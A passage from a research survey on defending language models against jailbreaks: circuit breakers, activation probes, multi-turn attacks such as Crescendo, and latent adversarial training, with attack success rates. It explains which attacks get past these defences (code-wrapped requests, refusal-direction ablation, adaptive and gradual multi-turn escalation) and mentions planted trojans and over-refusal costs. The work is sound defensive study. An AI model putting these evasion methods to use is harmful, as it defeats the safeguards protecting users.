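They also tracked activations token by token on a few prefilled answers about drugs and bombs. With plain wording, the activations diverged from the original model's during the prefilled text. When they spelled a drug's name with hyphens, Mistral's activations diverged only after it had started writing. The disguised wording evidently delayed the circuit breaker, but the answer still triggered it. The defence should work this way against unfamiliar phrasing, but one example isn't enough to tell how often it does.

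### The two data ablations and their cost

Two choices about the training data shaped the Llama-3 results. The first, adding harmful answers without their requests, more than halved the average ASR and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.1 points. A successful jailbreak suppresses the model's internal signal to refuse. Removing the request brings the model closer to that state without a jailbreak, which may be why this data helps against attacks absent from the training set.

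The second choice, putting refusals in the retain set, gave up some protection to preserve capability. The rerouting loss also covers the words of the request, so training without retained refusals can easily disrupt the activations that produce an ordinary refusal. The model can then break down over anything that looks harmful, which blocks attacks but makes it a worse assistant. Retaining refusals lets about four times as many attacks through, an increase of less than two percentage points.

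Circuit breakers also made both models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests and Claude 3 Opus 20.6%. For the models with circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues counted refusals using a measure of how improbable the text was as well as refusal phrases, since a broken answer may contain no words of refusal.

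A later test shows why that precaution matters. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained circuit breakers on the same two models and gave them 1,320 harmless prompts that models tend to mistake for harmful ones. Llama-3 answered 77.1% of them with garbled text, and Mistral 22.1%. The share that Llama-3 refused in recognisable words fell from 66.0% to 17.4%, so counting only refusal phrases would have suggested a large improvement. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell by only 0.18 points.

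Wertheizer and colleagues used a different dataset and applied the rerouting loss to layers 18 to 30 instead of layers 10 and 20, so these figures don't describe the models that Zou and colleagues released. The prompts were also much closer to harmful ones than an average WildChat request is. Still, the same loss gave a 6.2% refusal rate in one setting and garbled most answers in another, so its effect on answers to harmless prompts depends heavily on the training settings and on which prompts the tester picks.

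### Other methods trained on the same data

The protection against unseen attacks could come from the rerouting or from a good set of harmful examples. To compare the two, Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same circuit breaker and retain sets. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. The probe checked each token of the answer, and as soon as it flagged one, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. They set the probe's threshold to give about as many false alarms on WildChat as circuit breakers did.

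The comparison covers five conditions: the plain request, human-written jailbreaks, TAP, GCG and the embedding attack.

| Defence | Mistral, average ASR (%) | Llama-3, average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Small neural-network probe | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2 | 3.1 |

The linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, yet it achieved 89% of the circuit breakers' reduction on Mistral and 80% on Llama-3. On Mistral, the neural-network probe did better than circuit breakers on human-written jailbreaks (5.2% against 6.8%) and on the embedding attack (13.0% against 15.7%). Much of the generalization therefore seems to come from the dataset and from the information in the activations, whether the developer reads those activations or changes them.

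The remaining gap is hard to interpret. Circuit breakers train adapters in 21 layers, whereas each probe reads only one layer, so a probe with more trainable parameters might close the gap. But the test was easier for the probes, because the attacks were not optimized against them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who targets a probe can generally defeat it easily.

Ordinary refusal training on similar data does much worse than circuit breakers. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3 to refuse 2,000 harmful samples from the circuit breaker data. GCG then succeeded 62.0% of the time and prefilling 82.7%, compared with 0.0% and 0.6% against circuit breakers. When they also trained the model to refuse after a harmful opening, prefilling dropped to 3.0%, but GCG still succeeded 50.0% of the time. As with R2D2, training on outputs protected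 the model against the attack imitated in training but left it vulnerable to another.

The form of the loss also affects the attack success rate (ASR). Zou and colleagues replaced the rerouting loss on Llama-3 with one that pulls harmful activations towards a new random vector at each step. The average ASR rose from 2.5% to 9.7%, while the MT-Bench score stayed the same.

### Images, tool calls and other languages

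Zou and colleagues trained the models in the image and tool-call experiments on examples of those formats. For images, they had one model describe photographs and an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers based on the descriptions. They then alternated these samples with text-only ones while training LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which accepts images.

With circuit breakers, the model's compliance with 133 harmful prompts containing images fell from 77.4% to 2.3%. When an optimizer altered the images to draw out an agreeing answer, compliance fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. The training set contained no such altered images, so this second result tests a new attack, though in a format the model had trained on. Instructing the undefended model to refuse unsafe requests lowered its compliance to 12.0% on ordinary images, but it still complied with 96.2% of the prompts when the images were altered.

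For tool calls, the circuit-breaker researchers generated harmful requests from existing function definitions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo carry them out. On 100 harmful test requests, circuit breakers reduced Llama-3's compliance from 58% to 8%. When the attacker forced the reply to begin with the name of a function, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. To find out whether protection learned from text carries over to tool calls or images, a researcher would have to train on text alone and then test with tools or images.

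Language is the exception, because Zou and colleagues added no training data for it. They used Google Translate to translate the HarmBench requests into six languages and to translate the answers back for scoring. The figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

| Language | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 50.7 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 3.3 |
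| Italian | 50.7 | 6.6 | 26.6 | 3.7 |
| Ukrainian | 50.7 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 3.3 |
| Thai | 31.2 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Zulu | 6.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Guarani | 14.5 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 5.0 |

Most of the protection from circuit breakers carries over to translated requests. Llama-3 with circuit breakers complied with 3.5% of these on average, compared with 1.2% of the English requests. The Zulu result is weak evidence of protection, since both undefended models already complied with few Zulu requests, perhaps because they handle the language poorly.

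Scoring is a particular problem for such tests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks using low-resource languages scored 96.0% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model graded the content. Zou and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier and checked its output by hand, which avoids the cruder error of relying on refusal phrases alone.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, looked for the same kind of transfer in the activations. They took 159 HarmBench behaviours, rewrote them with random capital letters and in five other languages, and measured how far the defence moved the activations on each version. Their score is

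$$\mathrm{MMDR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a}\frac{d(h'_{a},h_{a})}{d(h'_{i},h_{i})},$$

where $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the activations of the original and the defended model on behaviour $i$, $a$ runs over its rewritten versions, and $d$ is a distance. If the defence moved even the least affected version as far as the unaltered text, the ratio would be 1. If it left one version where it was, the ratio would be 0.

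Llama-3 with circuit breakers scored 0.49 with cosine distance and 0.63 with straight-line distance, so on average the least affected rewriting of a behaviour got only about half to two thirds of the shift. The low ASR on translated requests suggests that a partial shift is often enough to stop a harmful answer, but the score doesn't measure that.

### Later tests with unseen attacks

Later studies of Llama-3 have mostly confirmed that circuit breakers resist GCG. Simko and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 2.9% on the released model, and Xie and colleagues measured 0.0%. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) is the exception, reporting that Llama-3 was safe on 65% of GCG prompts with circuit breakers and 84% without them. However, that paper describes the method as mapping inputs to a refusal direction, which the rerouting loss does not do.

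Attack suffixes optimized on other models also rarely succeed. Wertheizer and colleagues collected suffixes from 19 such models, and these succeeded 1.0% of the time on Mistral with retrained circuit breakers, compared with about a third on undefended Mistral. Some of that drop may come from the garbling that also affected harmless prompts.

Results differ for requests written as computer code. Xie and colleagues applied circuit breakers to four models and tested them on attacks including CodeAttack, which wraps a harmful request in code. Each cell gives the attack success rate (%) before and after this training.

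| Model | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | Prefilling | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.0 → 0.5 | 24.0 → 0.0 | 86.8 → 0.6 | 87.1 → 45.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.6 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 24.0 | 30.1 → 5.4 | 49.0 → 42.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8 → 1.0 | 82.0 → 0.0 | 95.8 → 0.6 | 86.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 10.6 → 1.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 0.2 | 89.6 → 9.8 |

CodeAttack predates circuit breakers, yet it succeeded on nearly half the requests to Llama-3. A GCG suffix adds odd tokens to a request but leaves the request and the expected answer in ordinary prose. CodeAttack changes the form of both, so the model may produce harmful content through activations that differ from those in the circuit breaker set. This would explain the difference in results between the two attacks, but Xie and colleagues didn't compare the activations.

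As with harm categories, Mistral generalized better than Llama-3. Llama-3's earlier refusal training can't fully explain the difference, because Gemma-7B also refused most plain requests initially and still ended up at 9.8%. Plain refusal training worked better than circuit breakers against CodeAttack on Llama-2, cutting the attack's success rate to 0.4% compared with 42.1%, but on Mistral it left the rate at 77.5%.

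The same study tested an attack that removes a direction associated with refusal from the model's activations. The attack succeeded 48.0% of the time on Llama-3 with circuit breakers when the attacker computed the direction on the undefended model. Zou and colleagues found that RepE, which also edits activations, succeeded only 8.7% of the time. A low ASR for one attack is evidently a poor predictor of the ASR for even similar attacks.

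These later studies still concern small models released in 2023 and 2024. When Wertheizer and colleagues tested circuit breakers in September 2026, they used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B again.

### Adaptive attacks

An attack can be unseen without being adaptive, that is, designed or optimized against the particular defence under test. CodeAttack was unseen in the tests above but not adaptive, because the attacker used it unchanged. Testing with such an attack shows how a defence copes with attempts that take no account of it, but not how it copes with someone who studies it and keeps trying.

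Among the ten conditions in the 2024 evaluation, GCG and the embedding attack both search for an input that makes the target begin its answer with agreement. A model with refusal training often goes on to give the harmful answer once it has agreed, but a model with circuit breakers may agree and then produce nonsense. The attack can therefore meet its objective without getting any harmful content, so a low ASR could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack had the wrong objective.

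Attacks with better-suited objectives succeeded much more often. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that a stronger embedding-space attack reached 100% ASR on the released models, as it did on undefended ones. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), a new suffix attack succeeded 23% of the time on Llama-3 with circuit breakers, compared with 2% for the usual version. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports 100% ASR on HarmBench with an adaptive attack that works through the prompt. This last result is the most damaging because the attack doesn't require editing embeddings, which users of a hosted chatbot can't do.

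It is less certain how much usable harmful content these attacks extract. Simko and colleagues scored the same answers from the released Llama-3 model with two judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, which grades harmfulness on a finer scale. For the REINFORCE suffix attack, HarmBench gave an ASR of 13.8% and StrongREJECT 3.8%. For the best of six embedding attacks on each behaviour, the figures were 90.2% and 29.3%.

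They think the HarmBench judge often relies on the first few tokens and so counts as harmful answers that begin harmfully and then become incoherent. Both judges performed well against human labels in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), but they are likely to disagree on these partly incoherent answers, which circuit breakers produce unusually often. Even according to the stricter judge, the embedding attack produced harmful answers for more than a quarter of the behaviours.

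These results weaken the argument that a defender who covers the harmful outputs needn't anticipate the inputs, because some inputs still led the model to produce harms whose categories were in the training data. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason in *AmpleGCG-Plus*. Their suffix generator succeeded on 10 of 520 requests to a Llama-2 model with circuit breakers, and they suspect that its suffixes led to internal representations that the circuit breaker set didn't contain. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, a dataset can include every harm category and still miss some of the activations through which a model produces those harms.

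## Defences trained on single prompts and tested on long conversations

Circuit breakers are trained on short harmful requests and answers, and Zou and colleagues claimed protection only for single-turn exchanges, meaning one message and one reply. Real users often talk to a chatbot over many turns, and an attacker can use those turns to escalate gradually from harmless questions until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start. The training data doesn't include this format, even if it covers every harm category in the conversation. Circuit breakers protect less well against such attacks than against single prompts, though studies disagree about how much less.

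### Human attackers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) tried to jailbreak defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, up to three red-teamers had 30 minutes each in an ordinary chat window. An attack counted as successful only if at least one human reviewer and GPT-4o agreed that it had worked.

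The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of the behaviours against circuit breakers and on 75.4% against latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model while an optimizer perturbs its activations. Six automated single-turn attacks combined succeeded on 8.3% and 10.0%, respectively. The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% against Cygnet, a higher rate than against plain circuit breakers, although Cygnet had resisted every prompt-based attack in the tests by Zou and colleagues.

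The comparison changes several things at once. The red-teamers could adapt to what the model wrote, start again, and choose among three settings for the randomness of its answers. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn, but Li and colleagues did not test people limited to a single message. The result therefore shows that skilled, persistent people can get past these defences, but only suggests that the extra turns are the reason.

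### A single-turn classifier applied to multi-turn answers

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the reason in the models' activations. They used Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually, to compare Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the released circuit-breaker version. They ran 20 automated attempts per model for each of ten harmful requests, with at most ten turns per attempt. Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the defended one. The defence reduced the success rate by about a sixth, compared with nine tenths for the mostly single-prompt attacks in the 2024 evaluation.

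The results for individual requests vary widely. Circuit breakers cut the success rate for incendiary weapons from 55.6% to 7.1%, while the rate for converting firearms rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. These figures are rough. With 20 attempts, each should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not, so some attempts seem not to have been counted. The researchers also sometimes disagreed with the automated scorer about what counted as a success, so they carried out five attacks by hand against the defended model and analysed those.

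To build a classifier, they ran 2,400 request-answer pairs from the circuit breaker set and 2,400 from the retain set through each model. For every answer token, they recorded the activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers. They took it from layer 20 in the defended model, one of the layers the rerouting loss acts on, and from layer 31, the last layer, in the original model. They then trained a small neural network to tell which set a vector came from. On the 20% of the data held out for testing, it was right 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the defended one.

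They then applied the classifier to the final, harmful answer of each conversation. If $p_i$ and $r_i$ are the user's message and the model's answer at turn $i$ of $n$, the input with the last $k$ turns is

$$x_k=p_{n-k+1}\,r_{n-k+1}\cdots p_n\,r_n.$$

At $k=1$ the model's input is only the last question and answer, and at $k=n$ it is the whole conversation. The classifier always runs on the tokens of $r_n$, so any change in its output must come from the text before them.

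In both models, the share of tokens classed as harmful tended to fall as $k$ grew, usually dropping sharply between one turn and two. The firearm conversation did not show this early drop, perhaps because the circuit breaker set contains little like it. With the full conversation in context, the answers lay closer to the harmless data than to the harmful. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the conversation with a direct version of the request, the share classed as harmful rose substantially, even though the answer was identical.

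This suggests that rerouting may fail when a harmless-looking conversation makes the final answer's activations resemble those for retained text, because the rerouting targets harmful-looking activations. The retain loss also trains the model to keep activations like those for retained text as they are.

The division into turns seems to matter little. When the researchers pasted each conversation into one long user message, the classifier's results were nearly identical, and the defended model still complied in four of the five cases. The defence fails to handle a long, innocuous context, which an attacker can conveniently build through conversation because the model writes much of it. Hiding the model's earlier answers from the final one raised the harmful share in some conversations and barely changed it in others, so the user's messages probably account for much of the attack's effect.

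The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the classifier's accuracy suggests. All five conversations had succeeded against the defended model. If the circuit breaker had fired, it would have stopped the attack by garbling the answer, so the activations at layer 20 were almost certain to look unrerouted. Testing the classifier on failed attacks would show whether it can distinguish them from successful ones. The results from the original model avoid part of this problem, since the same trend appears there without any circuit breaker, but those measurements come from the last layer, which the rerouting loss doesn't act on.

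### Whether the classifier or the representation fails

The experiment also doesn't establish that the model represents the answer as harmless. The classifier was trained on single exchanges and may misclassify anything else, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned some difference other than harmfulness. The circuit breaker and retain sets come from different sources, so style or topic could separate them. The high test accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the test data came from the same two sets. The data also appears to have been split by token, which would put tokens from the same answer in both training and test data.

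Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found signs that the failure comes from the classifier. They ran Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they computed a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, using 100 pairs matched by topic. They computed it once from the requests alone and once from the last turn of whole conversations, reading activations at the final token of the user's message.

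The direction learned from whole conversations separated harmful from harmless dialogues better as the conversation went on, and best when the model saw the full history. The direction learned from single prompts was less reliable and often pointed a different way. This suggests that the models' activations represent the harm more clearly with each turn, but in a form that a detector trained on single prompts partly misses. Directions learned from different attacks also had only low to moderate cosine similarity, so training on one kind of conversation may not cover the others.

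Some of that separation could have simpler causes. The harmful aim tends to be more explicit in late turns, as Husieva and Alvarez note. Their test set also paired requests about weapons or fraud with harmless ones on unrelated subjects, such as Napoleon's invasion of Russia, so a detector of sensitive topics could tell them apart.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in detectors. Activation classifiers trained on short inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on long ones. Designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over the whole input worked better, so the activations must have held usable information that the earlier classifiers diluted. Although their training data included multi-turn examples, the researchers describe multi-turn inputs as a problem they haven't fully solved. *NeuroFilter*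 (2026) instead tracks how the activations change from turn to turn.

Whether a defence fails can also depend on who runs the attack. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested GradSafe, which scores a prompt by how training on it would change the model's weights. After calibration on single prompts, GradSafe could tell human multi-turn attacks from ordinary chats. But it ranked successful Crescendo conversations as about as unsafe as harmless ones, or less so. At three turns, its detection score was 0.305, which is worse than random. Harmless early turns weaken the warning signs, and some real conversations are more heated than a carefully worded attack.

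These findings don't contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues outright, because the two studies examine different tokens. A model could represent the request in the user's last message as harmful and still process its own answer much as it would ordinary text. A direct test would be to train a classifier on harmful and harmless answers from real conversations, then apply it at the rerouted layers to both failed and successful attacks. If those layers contain information about whether an answer is harmful, rerouting should be able to learn to use it, and better data could help defenders.

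### Adding multi-turn data to the circuit breaker set

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, tried this on three models. They took the user turns from 1,680 dialogues generated by an attack called ActorAttack, used them to elicit harmful answers from another model, and added those answers to the circuit breaker set. Their appendix describes pairing each answer with a single-turn request. If the data was built that way, the new examples contain the kind of answer that a conversation elicits but not the conversation itself.

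The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column averages the refusal rates on four sets of harmless prompts. The rows marked "X-Boundary" are for a modified method that also uses the multi-turn data.

| Model | Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 9.4 |
| | Single-turn data | 36.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 |
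| | Multi-turn data added | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 34.8 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 8.2 |
| | Single-turn data | 63.0 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 12.4 |
| | Multi-turn data added | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 31.0 |
| | X-Boundary | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 12.1 |
| | Single-turn data | 46.0 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| | Multi-turn data added | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 45.6 |
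| | X-Boundary | 16.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 19.8 |

The training answers came from ActorAttack dialogues, so only RedQueen and Crescendo are unseen attacks. Adding the data still lowered the success rate of both on every model. Crescendo's rate fell by a relative 40% to 60%, less than ActorAttack's on each model. The Crescendo figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 attempts per model, so the drop from 18% to 10% on Llama-3 may represent four fewer successful attempts.

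The cost was severe. With the added data, circuit breakers refused between 31% and 46% of the harmless prompts, and a model that turns down so much will resist many attacks without recognising them. Lu and colleagues argue that harmless answers on sensitive subjects have activations close to the harmful ones, and that rerouting disrupts both. Their own method, X-Boundary, adds such borderline answers to the retain set, along with a third loss:

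$$L_{\text{sep}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\text{new}}^{\text{refusal}},\,r_{\text{orig}}^{\text{borderline}})\big).$$

It pushes the activations of refusals to a right angle with those of borderline answers. After training, most harmful text ends up among the refusal activations. This change brought over-refusal back to roughly the level of single-turn training or below, while attack success rose by at most four points. Most of the gain from multi-turn data therefore can't have come from indiscriminate refusal. But one of the four harmless test sets shares its source with the borderline examples, which makes the average look better than it should.

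All four sets consist of single prompts, so the effect on harmless conversations has not been measured. Problems are most likely there, because a gradually escalating attack looks like an ordinary discussion for most of its length. The only hint is a report from the 2024 red-teamers that one garbled answer from the circuit-breaker model ruined the rest of the conversation and forced them to restart. One of them expected legitimate users to run into this often.

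### Larger models, reasoning models and later tests

On Qwen2.5-14B, circuit breakers with multi-turn data cut Crescendo's success rate from 36% to 8% but raised average over-refusal from 4.8% to 47.8%. X-Boundary reached 12% with over-refusal of 7.8%. Circuit breakers did little for two small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. On the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama-8B, they lowered ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary lowered it to 34.0%. Circuit breakers also barely changed that model's compliance with plain harmful requests, so their weakness is not specific to conversations. Reasoning text may be another format that the training examples don't cover.

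An outside test of X-Boundary found similar results. On *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, X-Boundary reduced the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. The two defences tested there helped most with hacking, fraud and weapons, so protection in conversations also varies by harm category.

Circuit breakers trained only on single prompts may not be as weak as the 54.2% from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggests. In the table above, they roughly halved Crescendo's success rate on Llama-3, and *D-Judge* (2026) reports that they cut the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on the same model from 45.6% to 17.0%. The studies used different requests, attackers and judges. Automated attackers also rely on the target's answers to choose their next prompt, so garbled text may give them little to work with. D-Judge's own defence, which rewrites the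 model's answers to mislead the attacker's scoring, lowered the average to 10.7% without changing the weights, and to 3.0% when combined with circuit breakers. Bullwinkel and colleagues let their attacker take back up to ten failed turns, which would make poor feedback less of an obstacle.

Single-turn training can in principle protect a conversation, under conditions that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, set out for a method that acts on output probabilities instead of activations. They bound the expected number of harmful answers in a conversation, $R$, by

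$$R\le\big[1-\rho\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\big]B+L.$$

$B$ is a risk budget for the original model, measured on the conversations that the trained model has. $\rho$ is the share of that budget in contexts where the training data contains a request with the same intent. $\Delta$ measures how strongly training suppressed harmful tokens on those requests, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much a conversation can shift the probabilities of those tokens compared with the single prompt. $L$ is any risk that training adds elsewhere. Suppose training cuts the probability of harmful tokens to a twentieth of its original value, a conversation can shift it by a factor of two, and the data covers half the risk. Then $e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}$ is 4/20, and with $L=0$ the bound is 60% of $B$.

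If something similar holds for rerouting, training on every harmful intent isn't enough when the context moves the activations far from where they were during training. TRACE still let through 29.0% of attacks on average, compared with 52.8% for earlier defences, across seven types of multi-turn attack and five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

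## Latent adversarial training: perturbing activations instead of collecting attacks

A long conversation can move a model's activations away from those its safety training covered. Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves them deliberately during training. An optimizer alters the activations until the model is about to give a harmful answer, and the developer trains the model to refuse anyway. If jailbreaks work by shifting activations, a developer who trains against the most damaging shifts may not need to collect jailbreaks. Experiments on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters mostly support this for unseen attacks, but researchers have hardly tested it for unseen harm categories.

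### The objective and one training step

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, define LAT by splitting a model at one layer. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns a text $x_i$ into activations, and the second part, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into an output. With $y_i$ as the desired output and $\delta_i$ as the perturbation, the objective is

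$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model makes the desired output unlikely. The inner maximization searches for the most damaging perturbation, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the desired output anyway. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the perturbation's length. Without this bound, the optimizer could overwrite the request's activations entirely, leaving the model no request to respond to.

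Some perturbed states can't arise from any real text. Casper and colleagues see this as a potential advantage, since a failure that is hard to trigger by searching over prompts may be easier to trigger by searching over activations. However, some of the training may target states that no user could cause.

This version of LAT is untargeted, because the optimizer only pushes the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for jailbreaks, in which each request comes with a refusal $c_i$ and a specific harmful answer $r_i$. Writing $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities under the perturbation, the optimizer minimizes

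$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P_\delta(r_i)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(c_i)\big),$$

and the developer then trains the model to minimize the same expression with the two answers exchanged:

$$L_{\text{defense}}=-\log P_\delta(c_i)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(r_i)\big).$$

The training step below takes its radius and repetition counts from *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026). *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the same values for its LAT baseline.

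1. Draw a batch of harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. Add a perturbation to the activations of the request's tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues do this at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate bound at each.
3. Adjust the perturbation to lower $L_{\text{attack}}$. If its length exceeds 6, scale it back to 6, so that (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3.6, 4.8). Repeat 16 times.
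4. Keep the perturbation and adjust the model's weights to lower $L_{\text{defense}}$. Repeat four times.

Sheshadri and colleagues also train on harmless text without any perturbation, to preserve the model's other abilities.

A simplified example, in which each answer is a single token, shows what the perturbation adds. Suppose the unperturbed model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.05. The defence loss is then $-\ln 0.9-\ln 0.95=0.16$, so the weight update has little to correct. If the search finds a perturbation that changes the two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss rises to $-\ln 0.2-\ln 0.3=2.81$, which gives the update a much larger error to correct.

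Unlike the rerouting loss in circuit breakers, this loss acts on the output, so the model learns to write a refusal.

### When robustness training backfires

In March 2024, Casper and colleagues tested LAT on unforeseen failures, though not on jailbreaks. They trained an image classifier against small perturbations to either the pixels or the internal activations, then attacked it with 18 methods absent from training. LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack 68% more than pixel training did. Most checkpoints from pixel training were less robust to the 18 methods than the original classifier.

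The results on text were less clear. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT improved the same kind of trade-off on human-written adversarial texts by only 1.1% more than perturbing the embeddings did. The team also planted trojans, keywords that make a model output a fixed nonsensical string, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried to remove them by further training on clean data. LAT removed them better than embedding perturbations on one dataset and worse on another. With some settings, LAT, embedding perturbations and random perturbations all entrenched the trojans.

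*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar side effect in jailbreak tests of a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other researchers had trained against perturbed embeddings. GCG's success rate fell from 40% on the original model to 16% on the trained version, but PAIR's rose from 15% to 37% and TAP's from 21% to 34%. GCG's optimized tokens may resemble the trained perturbations more closely than the reworded prompts of PAIR and TAP do. The effect isn't inevitable, since PAIR's success rate fell when Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat against perturbed embeddings.

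### LAT against six jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues ran their jailbreak tests in July 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the training data, they had Mistral-7B write harmful requests, using examples from AdvBench, an earlier benchmark. They grouped these requests by similarity and kept one from each group. Zephyr-7B, a model tuned to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2 wrote the refusals.

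The table gives ASR in percent, as judged by StrongREJECT. The averages are calculated from the published figures. AutoPrompt searches for tokens much as GCG does. The many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, was combined with GCG. "Embedding" means refusal training with perturbed embeddings, and the LAT rows add perturbations at the four deeper layers.

| Model | Training | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | Average |
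|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 15.2 |
| | Refusal training | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| | R2D2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| | Embedding | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| | Embedding and LAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3 | None | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
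| | Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| | Embedding and LAT | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The training data contained no jailbreak prompts, so the low figures are good evidence that perturbations can stand in for example attacks. But on Llama-2, nearly all the improvement over refusal training came from perturbing the embeddings. Perturbing deeper layers as well lowered the average by only about half a percentage point, and most differences between those two rows are within the error margins. Llama-3 had no embedding-only run, so its results don't show how much the deeper perturbations contributed.

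Prefilling was the most successful of the six attacks against both LAT models. This may be because the training perturbs only the request's tokens and not the start of the answer.

LAT used about nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, whereas R2D2 used 6,558 times as many. LAT seemed to reduce capabilities only modestly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it lowered Llama-2's score from 46.4% to 45.4% and Llama-3's from 63.8% to 61.3%. On MT-Bench, Llama-2's score fell from 6.3 to 5.9 and Llama-3's from 8.4 to 8.3.

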